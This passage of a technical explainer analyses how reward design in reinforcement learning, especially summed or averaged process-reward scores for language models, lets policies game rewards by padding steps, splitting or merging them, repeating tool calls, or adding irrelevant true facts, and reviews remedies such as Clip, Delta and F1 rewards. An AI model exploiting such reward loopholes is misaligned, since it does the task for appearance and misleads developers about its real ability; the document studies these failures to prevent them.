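If the expert finishes quickly, the absorbing state appears in the expert's record and can earn a good reward. If only the policy falls over, the discriminator can penalise the state as unlike the expert's behaviour. Adding a constant c to every reward, including rₐ, now adds c / (1 − γ) to the return no matter when the run ends, so the constant no longer favours long or short runs.

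Kostrikov and colleagues first showed how much a policy could achieve from the reward's sign alone. They fixed an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so the reward −log(1 − D) was about 0.69 at every step, whatever the policy did. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task rewards survival, the policy scored about 1,000 without using any demonstrations. That was roughly a third of the expert's score and more than directly copying the expert's actions achieved. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward has captured the expert's behaviour.

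They then used two tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the policy failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while their full method learned quickly. But the published algorithm for that method also uses the third reward formula, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the absorbing state. In a separate experiment, they kept the third formula and changed only whether the absorbing state had a learned reward. They concluded that this formula also needs that learned reward.

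*Arrive and Survive* (2026) corrects a related omission in a newer method that learns to reach goals by comparing the states that tend to follow an action. Failure removes part of the possible future, but the method used only the relative frequency of the futures that remained, so it overrated policies that failed. Accounting for the missing part improved survival and goal-reaching in navigation and walking tasks.

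### What discounting changes

Stronger discounting weakens both incentives in the opening examples. At γ = 0.9, surviving forever at +1 per step is worth 10, the same as the goal. In the pit example, the discounted totals become about −10.8 for the pit and −8.1 for the goal, so the goal scores higher. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone ran six experiments on how discounting interacts with the generally positive or negative rewards that human trainers give. Research on this kind of training has found that strong discounting is necessary in tasks that end at a goal.

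The drawback of discounting is that it greatly shrinks distant rewards. At γ = 0.9, the goal's reward of 5 on the twentieth step adds less than 0.7 to the return. Discounting can also favour an early success over a more reliable later one. If success pays 1 and ends the run, then at γ = 0.99 certain success after 100 steps is worth 0.37, while a 50% chance of success after 10 steps is worth 0.45. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that over at most H steps, the discounted return can fall short of the probability of success by up to 1 − γᴴ. Keeping the gap below 0.05 over 100 steps requires γ of at least about 0.9995.

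A very high discount factor can make learning harder. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), all the continuous-control algorithms tested did worse when γ rose from 0.99 to 0.999.

### What time limits change

A time limit caps the reward for loitering, but it has to be very short to remove the incentive. With a reward of +1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, surviving for 11 steps is worth more than an immediate goal reward of 10.

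When each step is penalized, a policy can score higher by waiting for the time limit than by finishing the task. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) penalizes simulated pedestrians for the energy they use. If walking to the goal uses more energy than standing still until time runs out, standing still can be optimal. A time limit longer than twice the walking time at the most efficient speed prevents this. The other remedy is to add a penalty, when time runs out, for the energy a pedestrian would still need to reach the goal.

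*Sight Over Site* (2025) reports similar behaviour in an inspection robot, which during training often turned back and forth on the spot until time ran out. Its reward penalises a timeout as much as a collision and subtracts a small amount at each step.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two uses of a time limit. In one, the limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts five minutes. The policy then needs information about the remaining time, because the same position can call for different actions at different times. In one of the paper's examples, a policy can wait for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1, but every step after the jump gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, but a policy without information about the time cannot learn to do this.

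On Hopper, a policy given the time as an input learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the 300-step limit. The dive is correct for a reward summed only up to the limit, because falling afterward doesn't reduce the total. Without discounting, a policy that wasn't given the time stayed in place and collected at least the bonus for staying alive.

In other cases, the limit is only a convenience that lets training restart from varied situations. Treating the cut-off as a real ending then teaches the value function that no further reward was available. Pardo and colleagues instead *bootstrap*, which means adding the value function's estimate of the reward still to come. For a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the training target is

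- r, if the task really ended, for example because the robot fell;
- r + γv(s′), otherwise, including when time ran out.

With this change, a Hopper policy trained on runs of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes distinguishing real endings from timeouts as standard practice for the type of algorithm it uses.

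Bootstrapping corrects the estimate of future reward but doesn't change the reward itself. In the first example, a policy that loiters beside the goal for 50 steps collects about 39.5 before a timeout. If the value function is accurate, bootstrapping adds the other 60.5, so loitering is again worth 100, compared with 10 for reaching the goal. To make the policy reach the goal, the designer still has to lower the living bonus, raise the goal's reward or discount more strongly.

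## Summed step scores in language-model training

When step scores are summed, a process reward model (PRM) that scores every step between 0 and 1 works like a living bonus, which rewards a robot for each timestep it stays upright. A language model can collect more reward by adding lines, which is far easier than staying upright is for a robot.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, gave an early demonstration in mathematics. Their training maximised the average of

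α · Σₖ r(q, pₖ) + Correct(q, s) − β · log(π(s | q) / π₀(s | q)).

Here q is the question, s is the solution, pₖ is the solution up to step k, and r is the PRM's score. Correct(q, s) is the outcome reward for success, and the last term is the usual KL penalty, with π₀ as the original model. In the experiments, the PRM scores had weight 1, the success reward had weight 5, and β was 0.1, so a right answer added about as much reward as five well-scored steps.

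The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO. With the success reward alone, its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 24.90% to 30.58%. When they added the summed PRM scores to this reward, the number of steps and the length of the solutions rose sharply, and accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training questions.

### How a solution earned 146 points

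One sample shows what the policy had learned to do when asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", which name the stages of a solution without carrying them out. The PRM scored these between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji and scored 0.12 to 0.20. The whole response had a return of 146.42. Since a step adds at most 1 and a right answer adds 5, the response must have had more than 140 steps.

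The high scores at the start probably come from the PRM's labels. The researchers used eight completions per step, as in Math-Shepherd, but counted a step as correct if at least one reached the right answer. If each completion has a 25% chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds about 90% of the time. An empty step hardly changes those odds, so it usually gets the same label as the step before it.

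A better PRM would not have fully solved the problem. The existing one already gave the one-word steps low scores, but 0.12 is still above zero, so each step raised the sum.

The researchers then compared several ways of adding the PRM to the success reward. *Greedy* accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always chooses the most likely next token, and *sampled* accuracy is its accuracy when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

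| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success + summed PRM, epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Success + normalised PRM, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Success + normalised PRM, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Success + PRM with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Success + PRM with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Success + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

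Normalising the scores delayed the collapse, but accuracy still fell sharply from the third epoch. Filler that scores above the average still increases the sum, so a policy that finds such filler can keep adding it.

Gao and colleagues also tested padding without training. They took a correct solution to a word problem about baseball cards and padded it with nonsense steps such as "Step done", with copies of a middle step, or with copies of the last sentence. When the PRM's step scores were summed, nonsense steps and copied middle steps raised the return far above the original's.

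Averaging the step scores still favoured the padded solution once it had enough copies of the last sentence, and so did applying a length penalty. The text describes that penalty as constant for each step, but the formula in the appendix subtracts k · c from the score of step k, so the penalty grows with each step. With c = 0.01, filler that scores 0.95 per step would raise the total until about step 95. With a constant penalty of 0.01, it would raise the total indefinitely.

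### What Clip does to the incentive

Their first successful remedy, *Clip*, replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. Subtracting η makes every score below the threshold negative, and the minimum then sets everything above the threshold to zero. No step can earn a positive reward, so filler can at best leave the sum unchanged.

The four responses from the earlier worked example show the effect with η = 0.8. The last column assumes that the full solution recovers from its weak third step (score 0.3) and reaches the right answer.

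| Response | Original sum | Clipped sum | Clipped sum + success reward of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 2.9 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Padded with six filler steps | 8.6 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Stopped after step two | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| One empty sentence | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Padding no longer raises the total, but the clipped scores alone now favour stopping early, because each further step can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. A higher threshold strengthens this incentive. At η = 1, Clip is the same as subtracting 1 from every score, so even a step scored 0.95 lowers the total by 0.05.

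The policy gains from continuing only through the success reward. In this example, the full solution scores better on average than writing nothing only if its chance of being right is above 10%, since 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. On problems that the policy almost never solves, giving up early would score higher. Training showed no general collapse of this kind. Greedy accuracy with Clip was within 0.3 points of the accuracy from training on success alone, and sampled accuracy was 1.35 points higher.

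The other remedy, *Delta*, rewards differences between adjacent scores, so the total does not grow with the number of steps. Clip and Delta together gave the best greedy accuracy in the table, but they did more to prevent damage than to improve on the success reward. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, adding the repaired PRM scores changed greedy accuracy on MATH by −0.42 to +0.86 points compared with training on the success reward alone. Sampled accuracy improved by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

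### Penalties for length

A length penalty is a sum in which every term is negative. Developers use such penalties to shorten the long reasoning that many models write before they answer. In *Beyond Token Length* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the unit is the paragraph, which stands in for a reasoning step. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and S* is the number of paragraphs in the shortest correct one. A correct solution with S paragraphs receives

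1 − β(S − S*),

with β = 0.01. A wrong solution earns nothing for being short but still pays for paragraphs beyond S*.

When the correctness reward was removed, leaving only the penalties, accuracy fell to 8.8% on MATH and to zero on AIME, a harder competition. Responses on AIME averaged 542 tokens, compared with 4,502 for the full method, which scored 50.0%.

A correctness reward does not always prevent truncation. Wu and colleagues also trained a model with ShorterBetter, an existing method that penalises responses with more tokens than the shortest correct one. Accuracy was stable for about the first 200 training steps, then declined as the responses kept shrinking. Eventually, the section reserved for reasoning was empty.

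They also compared penalties per paragraph and per token, using a 7-billion-parameter model. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, and GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems.

| Penalty | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 91.8% | 4,053 | 85.6% | 508 |
| 0.01 per extra paragraph | 92.0% | 1,353 | 89.0% | 344 |
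| 0.001 per token | 64.2% | 598 | 66.6% | 92 |
| Both | 72.0% | 502 | 61.8% | 109 |

The paragraph penalty looks much safer, but it was also much weaker. The two penalties would be equal only if paragraphs were ten tokens long. At 0.001 per token, 1,000 extra tokens cancel the reward for a right answer. The comparison shows the damage a strong penalty can do but does not separate the effect of the penalty's unit from that of its size.

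Counting paragraphs also creates an incentive for *step merging*, or putting the same content into fewer steps. Early in training, the policy wrote fewer paragraphs and fewer tokens. Later, the total length stopped falling and individual paragraphs grew because the policy had begun to join separate steps into one paragraph. With β at 0.1, merging began early and the final responses were longer than with smaller values of β, though accuracy on MATH500 remained high.

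The researchers stopped training once the total length stopped falling, which limits merging but leaves the incentive to merge in place. They had found beforehand that paragraphs correlated with reasoning steps at 0.661 in the starting model's responses. This is weak evidence that paragraphs still track steps after the policy has learned to merge.

A baseline can accidentally create the same incentive. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average process reward of the other responses from each step's reward. The total subtracted then depended on the number of steps, so if two responses had the same total reward, the one with more steps ended up with less after the subtraction. The policy eventually wrote a single step with an enormous number of tokens, which left the PRM with no intermediate steps to score.

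### Bonuses for each turn

An agent that uses tools works in *turns*. In each turn, the model writes some text, calls a program such as a database search, and reads the result. Developers may reward each turn or call to encourage tool use, and these rewards add up as step scores do.

*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting particular frames. In one experiment, each turn before the answer earned 0.2, up to a total of 0.6, and a right answer earned 1. The average number of turns rose above three. Then, around step 270, training collapsed, and the model stopped reasoning and gave random answers after very few turns.

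Some methods try to prevent such problems by giving process rewards only when the final answer is right, and Liu and colleagues list several in their survey. This removes the reward for padding a wrong answer, but among right answers, those with more turns still get a higher total reward. When He and colleagues made their bonus conditional on a right answer, training collapsed even sooner, around step 170.

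The early rise in turns is consistent with summing the scores, but the collapse is not, because the sum alone would favour three turns that earn the bonus, followed by an answer. The researchers attribute the collapse to training over many turns being unstable, which the bonus made worse. They also trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

The final version of the reward gave a bonus at most once for each type of action, and only when the answer was correct. Accuracy then rose steadily for about 1,100 steps. This version also gave zero reward to runs with repeated or inconsistent actions, so the improvement may not come from the new bonus alone.

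Unconditional bonuses for particular actions led to more obvious padding. In one example, the model asked for the frame number at 0:22 three times, received 527 each time, and then guessed the answer.

A cap limits the reward from such padding. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives 0.1 per valid tool-call turn, up to a maximum of 1, with +1 for success and −1 for failure. A failed run therefore totals at most 0 and a successful run at least 1, so success always scores higher. But a run with three useful calls can still gain 0.7 from seven useless ones.

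*Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to reason about charts, replaced a reward for longer reasoning after the policy began to repeat identical steps. The new reward is 0.5 at 100 tokens and 1 above a higher threshold, so writing more beyond that threshold does not increase it.

### When extra tool calls are free

A bounded reward can still lead to heavy padding if failed attempts aren't penalized. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions with tools. Each question had a reference list of 3.15 tool calls on average. One version of the reward measured *recall*, the share of the reference calls that the model made with the right arguments. This reward had a fixed maximum, but every extra call gave the model another chance to match an item on the list, with no penalty for a miss.

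After 100 training steps, the model made 18.33 calls per question, and about half of them were to a tool it had already used. It found 98% of the required tools, but in 97% of runs it used up its allowance without giving an answer. The reward did not depend on the answer, so the model was not penalized for failing to give one.

The researchers then rewarded the *F1 score*, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the model's calls that match the list. If the model makes n calls, the list contains g, and M of them match, then

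F1 = 2M / (n + g).

An extra call now raises the expected score only if its chance of matching exceeds M / (n + g), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.9, the call must have more than a 45% chance of matching. With this reward, the model made 3.06 calls per question and always finished, even though the reward still didn't depend on the answer.

*ASTRA* (2026) reports a similar comparison with all other training settings held fixed. Rewarding recall alone made the number of turns grow rapidly until training collapsed. Rewarding precision alone made the number of turns drop sharply, while rewarding F1 kept it stable.

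F1 works only if the matching is reliable. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to critique answers, rewarding it for critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward was recall, the model wrote too many critiques. A later version used F1, but after long training the model repeated identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In the chemistry experiment, a program compared the calls exactly and counted every repeat against precision. In the critique experiment, a language model judged the similarity, and the researchers had to change the judge's instructions so that it checked for repetition first.

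Penalties for tool calls can also be too strong. *S1-VL* (2026), a model that can process images with tools while it reasons, first had a tool-use reward that gave full marks for making no calls, and the policy stopped using tools altogether. The revised reward gives nothing for zero calls, full marks for one, and less for each call after that. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows some extra calls before applying a penalty. If a task needs four calls, the penalty applies only to calls beyond the sixth.

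*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) takes an approach close to Clip. Each tool call scores −1 if it matches a known form of padding, such as running the same command repeatedly, and 0 otherwise, so the policy cannot increase this part of its reward by making more calls. Other forms of padding go unpenalized, but so do ordinary calls, which gives the policy less incentive to stop early than a penalty on every call would.

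Discounting penalizes every call, useful or not. *ProCredit* (2026) shows that inserting a turn that changes nothing reduces the credit of earlier turns by 1 − γ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. With γ = 0.95, the reduction is 5% of that value. A large bonus for the extra turn can outweigh this reduction. If the future rewards are worth 1 and the extra turn earns 0.2, the turn adds 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 and subtracts 0.05, so padding still raises the credit by 0.14.

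### Sums that leave no room for padding

Some developers avoid these problems by dropping step rewards. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives its agent only an outcome reward, partly so that the agent cannot earn reward for the form of its tool calls. *TRACE* (2026) keeps a reward for each turn but bases it on changes in estimated progress, so redundant turns cannot inflate the total.

A policy that rarely succeeds improves much less without step rewards. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single AIME problem that it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Its success rate reached 10.2% with a reward only for the right answer, and 92.2% with added rewards for five intermediate results.

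The dense reward did not lead to padding here, probably because it gave credit only for a fixed set of five results, so a sentence containing none of them did not raise the score. Designing such a reward requires knowing the main steps of the solution in advance, which is easy for one chosen problem but much harder for thousands.

Partial credit also did not guarantee a finished solution. In another run, Clay and colleagues started from a model they had trained to avoid the correct answer. Its average reward climbed to about 0.6 as it learned to reach intermediate results, but it never solved the problem in 128 test attempts.

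## Averaged step scores

Averaging the step scores removes the automatic reward for writing more, although high-scoring filler can still dilute a bad step. Averaging also gives the policy a new way to change its reward, because in most language-model training the policy determines where each step ends and therefore how many steps the total is divided by.

### Moving the boundaries between steps

Suppose a PRM scores correct steps 1 and wrong steps 0, and a solution has four correct steps and one wrong one. The policy can change the mean score without changing any claim in the solution.

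| Change | Correct steps | All steps | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Split each correct step in two | 8 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Split the wrong step into two wrong steps | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Merge the correct steps into one | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

The policy can therefore raise the mean through *step splitting* when this adds correct steps, and through *step merging* when this combines several wrong steps into one. Merging a whole solution containing an error into a single step is risky, because the mean becomes 1 if the PRM misses the error and 0 if it catches it.

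Averaging over tokens instead of steps makes step boundaries irrelevant, but the policy can still raise the average by describing the correct parts at greater length. A denominator that the policy cannot change avoids both problems. For example, Clay and colleagues gave credit for five known intermediate results, so extra sentences could not change the denominator.

### The mean against the minimum on medical questions

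The most direct test of the mean as a training reward is a comparison on medical exam questions in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. Its method, PROSE, trains a model on the test questions without using the answers. For each question, the policy generated 32 responses, and a medical PRM scored every reasoning step between 0 and 1. The reward was the aggregate of a response's step scores, or zero if the response had no readable final answer.

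The researchers tested this on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and averaged accuracy over 16 sampled responses per question. Training with the minimum step score raised accuracy 8.5 points above the untrained model's, and the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75. When they used the mean instead, the reward approached 1.0 but accuracy fell slightly.

They attribute the failure to dilution, but they report no step counts for the run. If one of n steps scores 0.2 and the rest score 1, the mean is 1 − 0.8/n, so a mean of 0.99 needs 80 steps. Responses could have at most 2,048 tokens, which allows about 25 tokens per step. If the responses had only ten steps, a mean of 0.99 would imply a minimum of at least 0.9, well above what training on the minimum achieved.

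The policy trained on the mean either diluted its low-scoring steps with a great many short ones or found text that the PRM scored highly almost throughout. Text of the second kind would have scored well under the minimum too. The mean may make such text easier to find, because improving any step raises the mean, while the minimum responds only to the weakest step. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can exploit the mean, but weaker evidence about how it did so.

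### Averages over claims

The same incentive appears when the scored pieces are factual claims. *FActScore* (2023) breaks a long answer into short claims and calculates its *factual precision*, the share of claims that a knowledge source supports. It warns that text with fewer facts may score higher. *Core* (2024) suggests that a model could also score well by stating obvious facts or repeating the ones most likely to be true.

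*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) uses a version of this score as a training reward. An answer with T claims, F of them supported, earns F / (T + 1). Adding a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being supported exceeds the current reward, nearly the same condition as for an ordinary mean. The added 1 matters mainly for very short answers. One supported claim earns 0.5 and thirty earn 0.97, so the policy cannot earn the full reward by stating one safe fact.

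They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
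| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision + bonus for supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision + relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers much more accurate, but the judge rated them lower. Chen and colleagues found that some of the facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a bonus for more supported claims made the problem worse, even though precision rose again. Rewarding an answer for beating the original model's answer in an overall comparison mostly fixed the problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

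The paper's introduction also describes a policy that learned to write much shorter answers when trained only for factuality. The run in the table did not lose detail this way. It made fewer claims, about 40 instead of 46, but more of them were supported. The added 1 in the denominator may have helped, although its effect is small at this length.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, repeated the training with a tenth of the original number of steps. They found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the model's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. However, these claims were about as common with the other methods that produced long answers. Removing them lowered precision by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 for the trained one. Irrelevant facts still raise the reward, but this short run gives no sign that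 the policy had learned to add them.

### Averages over tokens

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded a model for its own confidence. Their score is how far the model's next-token predictions are from a uniform distribution, averaged over the response. In one experiment, a frozen copy of the starting model calculated the score. Around the 100th update, the policy began to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. Responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

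This looks like dilution. If the frozen model finds the extra problem and its solution highly predictable, those tokens raise the average score of a response whose real answer is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues instead emphasise that the scorer was frozen, and training stayed stable when the current policy scored its own responses. The two explanations are compatible, since averaging rewards the policy for adding predictable text, and a fixed scorer gives it time to find text that scores well.

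Updating the scorer may not be enough, though. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried the method in *ScalePRM*, and accuracy collapsed after about 150 steps. The model became confident in wrong answers, which would raise the average without any padding.

### How 19 steps became 39

In the main experiments in *ScalePRM*, the policy controlled the step boundaries. Rahman and colleagues first taught the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B to enclose each step in tags, then trained it with GRPO on 16 solutions per problem. Their PRM wrote a short justification for each step, marked the step correct or incorrect, and gave a verdict on the whole solution. It had no access to the right answers, and its training labels came from majority votes among 16 machine-written checks of each step.

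They compared four ways of turning this output into a training signal. The simplest used only the verdict. Another, Step-Augmented Process Rewards, gave a correctly formatted solution

0.4 · (k / n) + 0.6 · y,

where k of the n steps are marked correct, and y is 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the average number of steps rose throughout training along with the reward, and accuracy was the lowest of the four.

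One problem asked for the sum of all integer bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97, with both numbers written in base b. The policy solved it in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270, reaching the right answer, 70, both times. The earlier solution converted the two numbers to base 10 in two steps, while the later one took nine, including separate steps to state that each was a number in base b.

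The formula gives surprisingly little reward for this. If the PRM marks every step correct, k/n is 1 in both cases and the extra steps earn nothing. Suppose instead that it marks one step wrong in each solution and gives both a favourable verdict:

- 19 steps: 0.4 × 18/19 + 0.6 ≈ 0.979
- 39 steps: 0.4 × 38/39 + 0.6 ≈ 0.990

The longer solution scores about 0.011 higher. Fixing the wrong step in the shorter one would have added 0.021, so doubling the number of steps raises the score about half as much as correcting the error.

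GRPO can turn this small difference into a strong signal because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight of the 16 solutions have 19 steps and eight have 39, each with one step marked wrong and a favourable verdict. The standard deviation is only about 0.005, so the longer solutions have an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. A reward for the verdict alone would also give right solutions +1 and wrong ones −1 in a group split evenly between them.

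If the verdicts were evenly split, the standard deviation of the combined reward would be about 0.3, and a difference of 0.011 would change the advantage by only 0.04. The pressure to add steps should therefore be strongest on problems where all 16 verdicts agree, which become more common as the policy improves. The formulas show that this mechanism is possible, but Rahman and colleagues do not report how often all 16 verdicts agreed, so we can't tell how much of the growth it caused.

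Real groups also contain other differences, which increase the standard deviation. For example, a solution with two wrong steps out of 19 would score a further 0.021 lower. Chen and colleagues' version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the difference would stay at 0.011.

### When step marks cancel part of the advantage

The number of steps also increased under *Selective Advantage*, which involves no averaging. It starts with the advantage computed from the verdict. If that advantage is positive, only tokens in steps the PRM marks correct keep it, and if it is negative, only tokens in steps marked wrong do. All other tokens get zero.

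This rule had the highest accuracy of the four, averaging 44.0% over MATH-500 and two years of AIME, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But in a run without a penalty for steps, the number of steps kept growing. The paper does not define that penalty or state whether the 44.0% run used it, so the accuracy is not evidence that this growth is harmless.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the growth to the PRM's difficulty with long solutions. It marked few of their steps wrong, so the rule filtered out almost nothing. The formula suggests another reason. In a group where half the solutions have an advantage of +1 and half −1, a filler sentence might appear equally often in both halves. If the PRM always marks it correct, it gets +1 in the first half and 0 in the second, an average of +0.5. With the verdict's advantage alone, it would average zero. If the PRM always marked it wrong, it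 would average −0.5.

At any point in a solution, another safe remark therefore looks better than a difficult step that might fail. Putting off the difficult step also carries no penalty, because a later step's score does not affect the credit for earlier ones. This padding comes from protecting correct steps against negative advantages, not from dilution.

### Why another rule led to a single step

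The fourth rule, *Global Step-Reward*, had the opposite effect. It comes from *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a policy and its verifier together. In a solution with K steps, each step earns +1/K if the verifier marks it correct and −1/K if wrong. Dividing by K was meant to remove any preference for many steps or few. In Rahman and colleagues' run without a step penalty, however, the policy eventually put its entire solution inside one pair of step tags.

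The reason lies in what happens after the division. GRPO calculates a baseline b, the average reward of all the steps in all the group's solutions. It subtracts b from every step's reward and divides by the standard deviation. For a token in the first step, the advantage is the sum of these results over the whole solution. Before the division by the standard deviation, it is

(r₁ − b) + (r₂ − b) + … + (r_K − b) = R − Kb,

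where R is the total of the solution's step rewards. A positive b therefore charges the policy for every step, and a negative b pays it for every step.

Suppose the solutions in a group have ten steps on average. If the PRM marks every step correct, each solution has R = 1 and b is 0.1. If it marks every step wrong, R = −1 and b is −0.1.

| Steps in the solution | R − Kb, all steps correct | R − Kb, all steps wrong |
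|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 |

The policy gains by merging steps on problems where most are correct and by splitting them where most are wrong. As the policy improves, positive baselines become more common, which fits a collapse that came after some initial training.

Unlike an ordinary baseline, this one changes which behaviour earns the most reward, because training subtracts b once for each step and the policy chooses the number of steps, K. Subtracting a single baseline from each solution's total would avoid the problem.

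Dividing by K gives correct solutions the same total reward whatever their length, because ten correct steps at 1/10 add up to the 1 that a lone correct step earns. The repeated subtraction then favours the solution with fewer steps. Rahman and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to the division itself, because a lone correct step earns 1/1 rather than a diluted reward such as 1/10. The PRM also contributed, because it tried to break the single block into smaller steps and usually marked the first one correct, so a merged solution could get full credit even if an error came later.

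Dividing by the standard deviation can make the penalty for taking more steps very large. Suppose all steps in a group are correct, and half the solutions have five steps while half have 15. The baseline is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.058, so the first tokens of a five-step solution have a step advantage of 0.5 / 0.058, or about 8.7. Rahman and colleagues weighted the step advantage by 0.2, which reduces it to about 1.7. A favourable verdict in an evenly split group adds only 0.8, so the number of steps can affect the total advantage more than whether the solution is right.

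*RL Tango* used much smaller weights with GRPO, starting at 0.1 and falling to 0.001. At the final weight, the same five-step solution would gain less than 0.01. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1% with this schedule, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with outcome rewards alone. The improvement cannot be credited to the step formula alone, because the verifier was also learning throughout. Rahman and colleagues report 41.2% for their version, almost the same as for the verdict alone, but again do not state whether that run included a penalty for steps.

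Subtracting an average at each step worked in *ProRL*, the recommender experiment described earlier, because the summed rewards grew with the number of steps. Global Step-Reward already removes that growth by dividing by K, so the subtraction corrects for length a second time. Cheng and colleagues' baseline led to a one-step collapse for a related reason.

### Reward per unit of time

Penalizing each step is sometimes exactly right. For example, a courier who takes one job after another without end might choose between short jobs, which pay 10 and take 5 minutes, and long jobs, which pay 30 and take 20. Short jobs pay 2 per minute and long ones 1.5, so the courier earns 120 an hour from short jobs and 90 from long ones.

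The *average-reward objective* maximises this long-run rate. Problems in which actions take different amounts of time are called *semi-Markov*, and for a repeating cycle the rate is

ρ = E[R] / E[T],

the expected reward per cycle divided by the expected time per cycle. If ρ\* is the best achievable rate, the best policy also maximises E[R] − ρ\*E[T] in each cycle. This is R − Kb again, with time instead of the number of steps and ρ\* as the baseline. For the courier, ρ\* is 2, so a short job is worth 10 − 10 = 0 and a long one 30 − 40 = −10. The charge of 40 is what the courier could have earned from short jobs in the same 20 minutes.

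This objective suits tasks that repeat without end, such as packing boxes, because a robot that finishes one box sooner can start the next one sooner. It could also suit a language model with a fixed number of tokens for a long queue of problems, because tokens saved on one problem would help to solve another.

If the courier can do only one job, it should be the one that pays 30. The 15 minutes saved by taking the short job earn nothing, so the longer job should not be penalised for its time. Most training on reasoning problems is closer to this case, because the policy has to solve the problem it was given and stopping early does not help with any other problem. Averaging still favours a few quick, easy gains over a longer solution with a higher total, which is why stopping early raised the mean in the earlier worked example.

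Averaged step scores also differ from a true rate because they divide by steps rather than time. A courier's 20-minute job still takes 20 minutes if it is called one step, but a language model can shrink the denominator by merging several steps into one. Dividing by tokens or computing time would prevent this, although the policy could still choose how much of either to use.

Even when the unit is fixed, the average reward rate per response can also differ from the long-run rate. The long-run rate divides total reward by total time, while the per-response average divides each response's reward by its own length and then averages the results. Suppose solving a problem gives a reward of 1. Policy A solves half its problems in one step and fails on the others after nine steps, while policy B solves every problem in four steps. The per-response average favors A, at 0.5 to 0.25, but the long-run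 rate favors B, at 0.25 to 0.1.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 50% | 100% |
| Average steps per problem | 5 | 4 |
| Long-run reward per step | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Average of each problem's reward per step | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Policy B solves more problems and earns more per step in the long run. Training on each response's average would still favour policy A, because A's one-step successes count four times as much as B's successes, and its long failures lower its score no more than short ones would.

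## A single score at the end of the response

In standard RLHF, the reward model scores the finished response once, and the training program assigns that score to the last token. Adding a sentence therefore raises the reward only if it raises that score. The scale's zero point does not favour longer or shorter responses, whereas it can when scores are summed.

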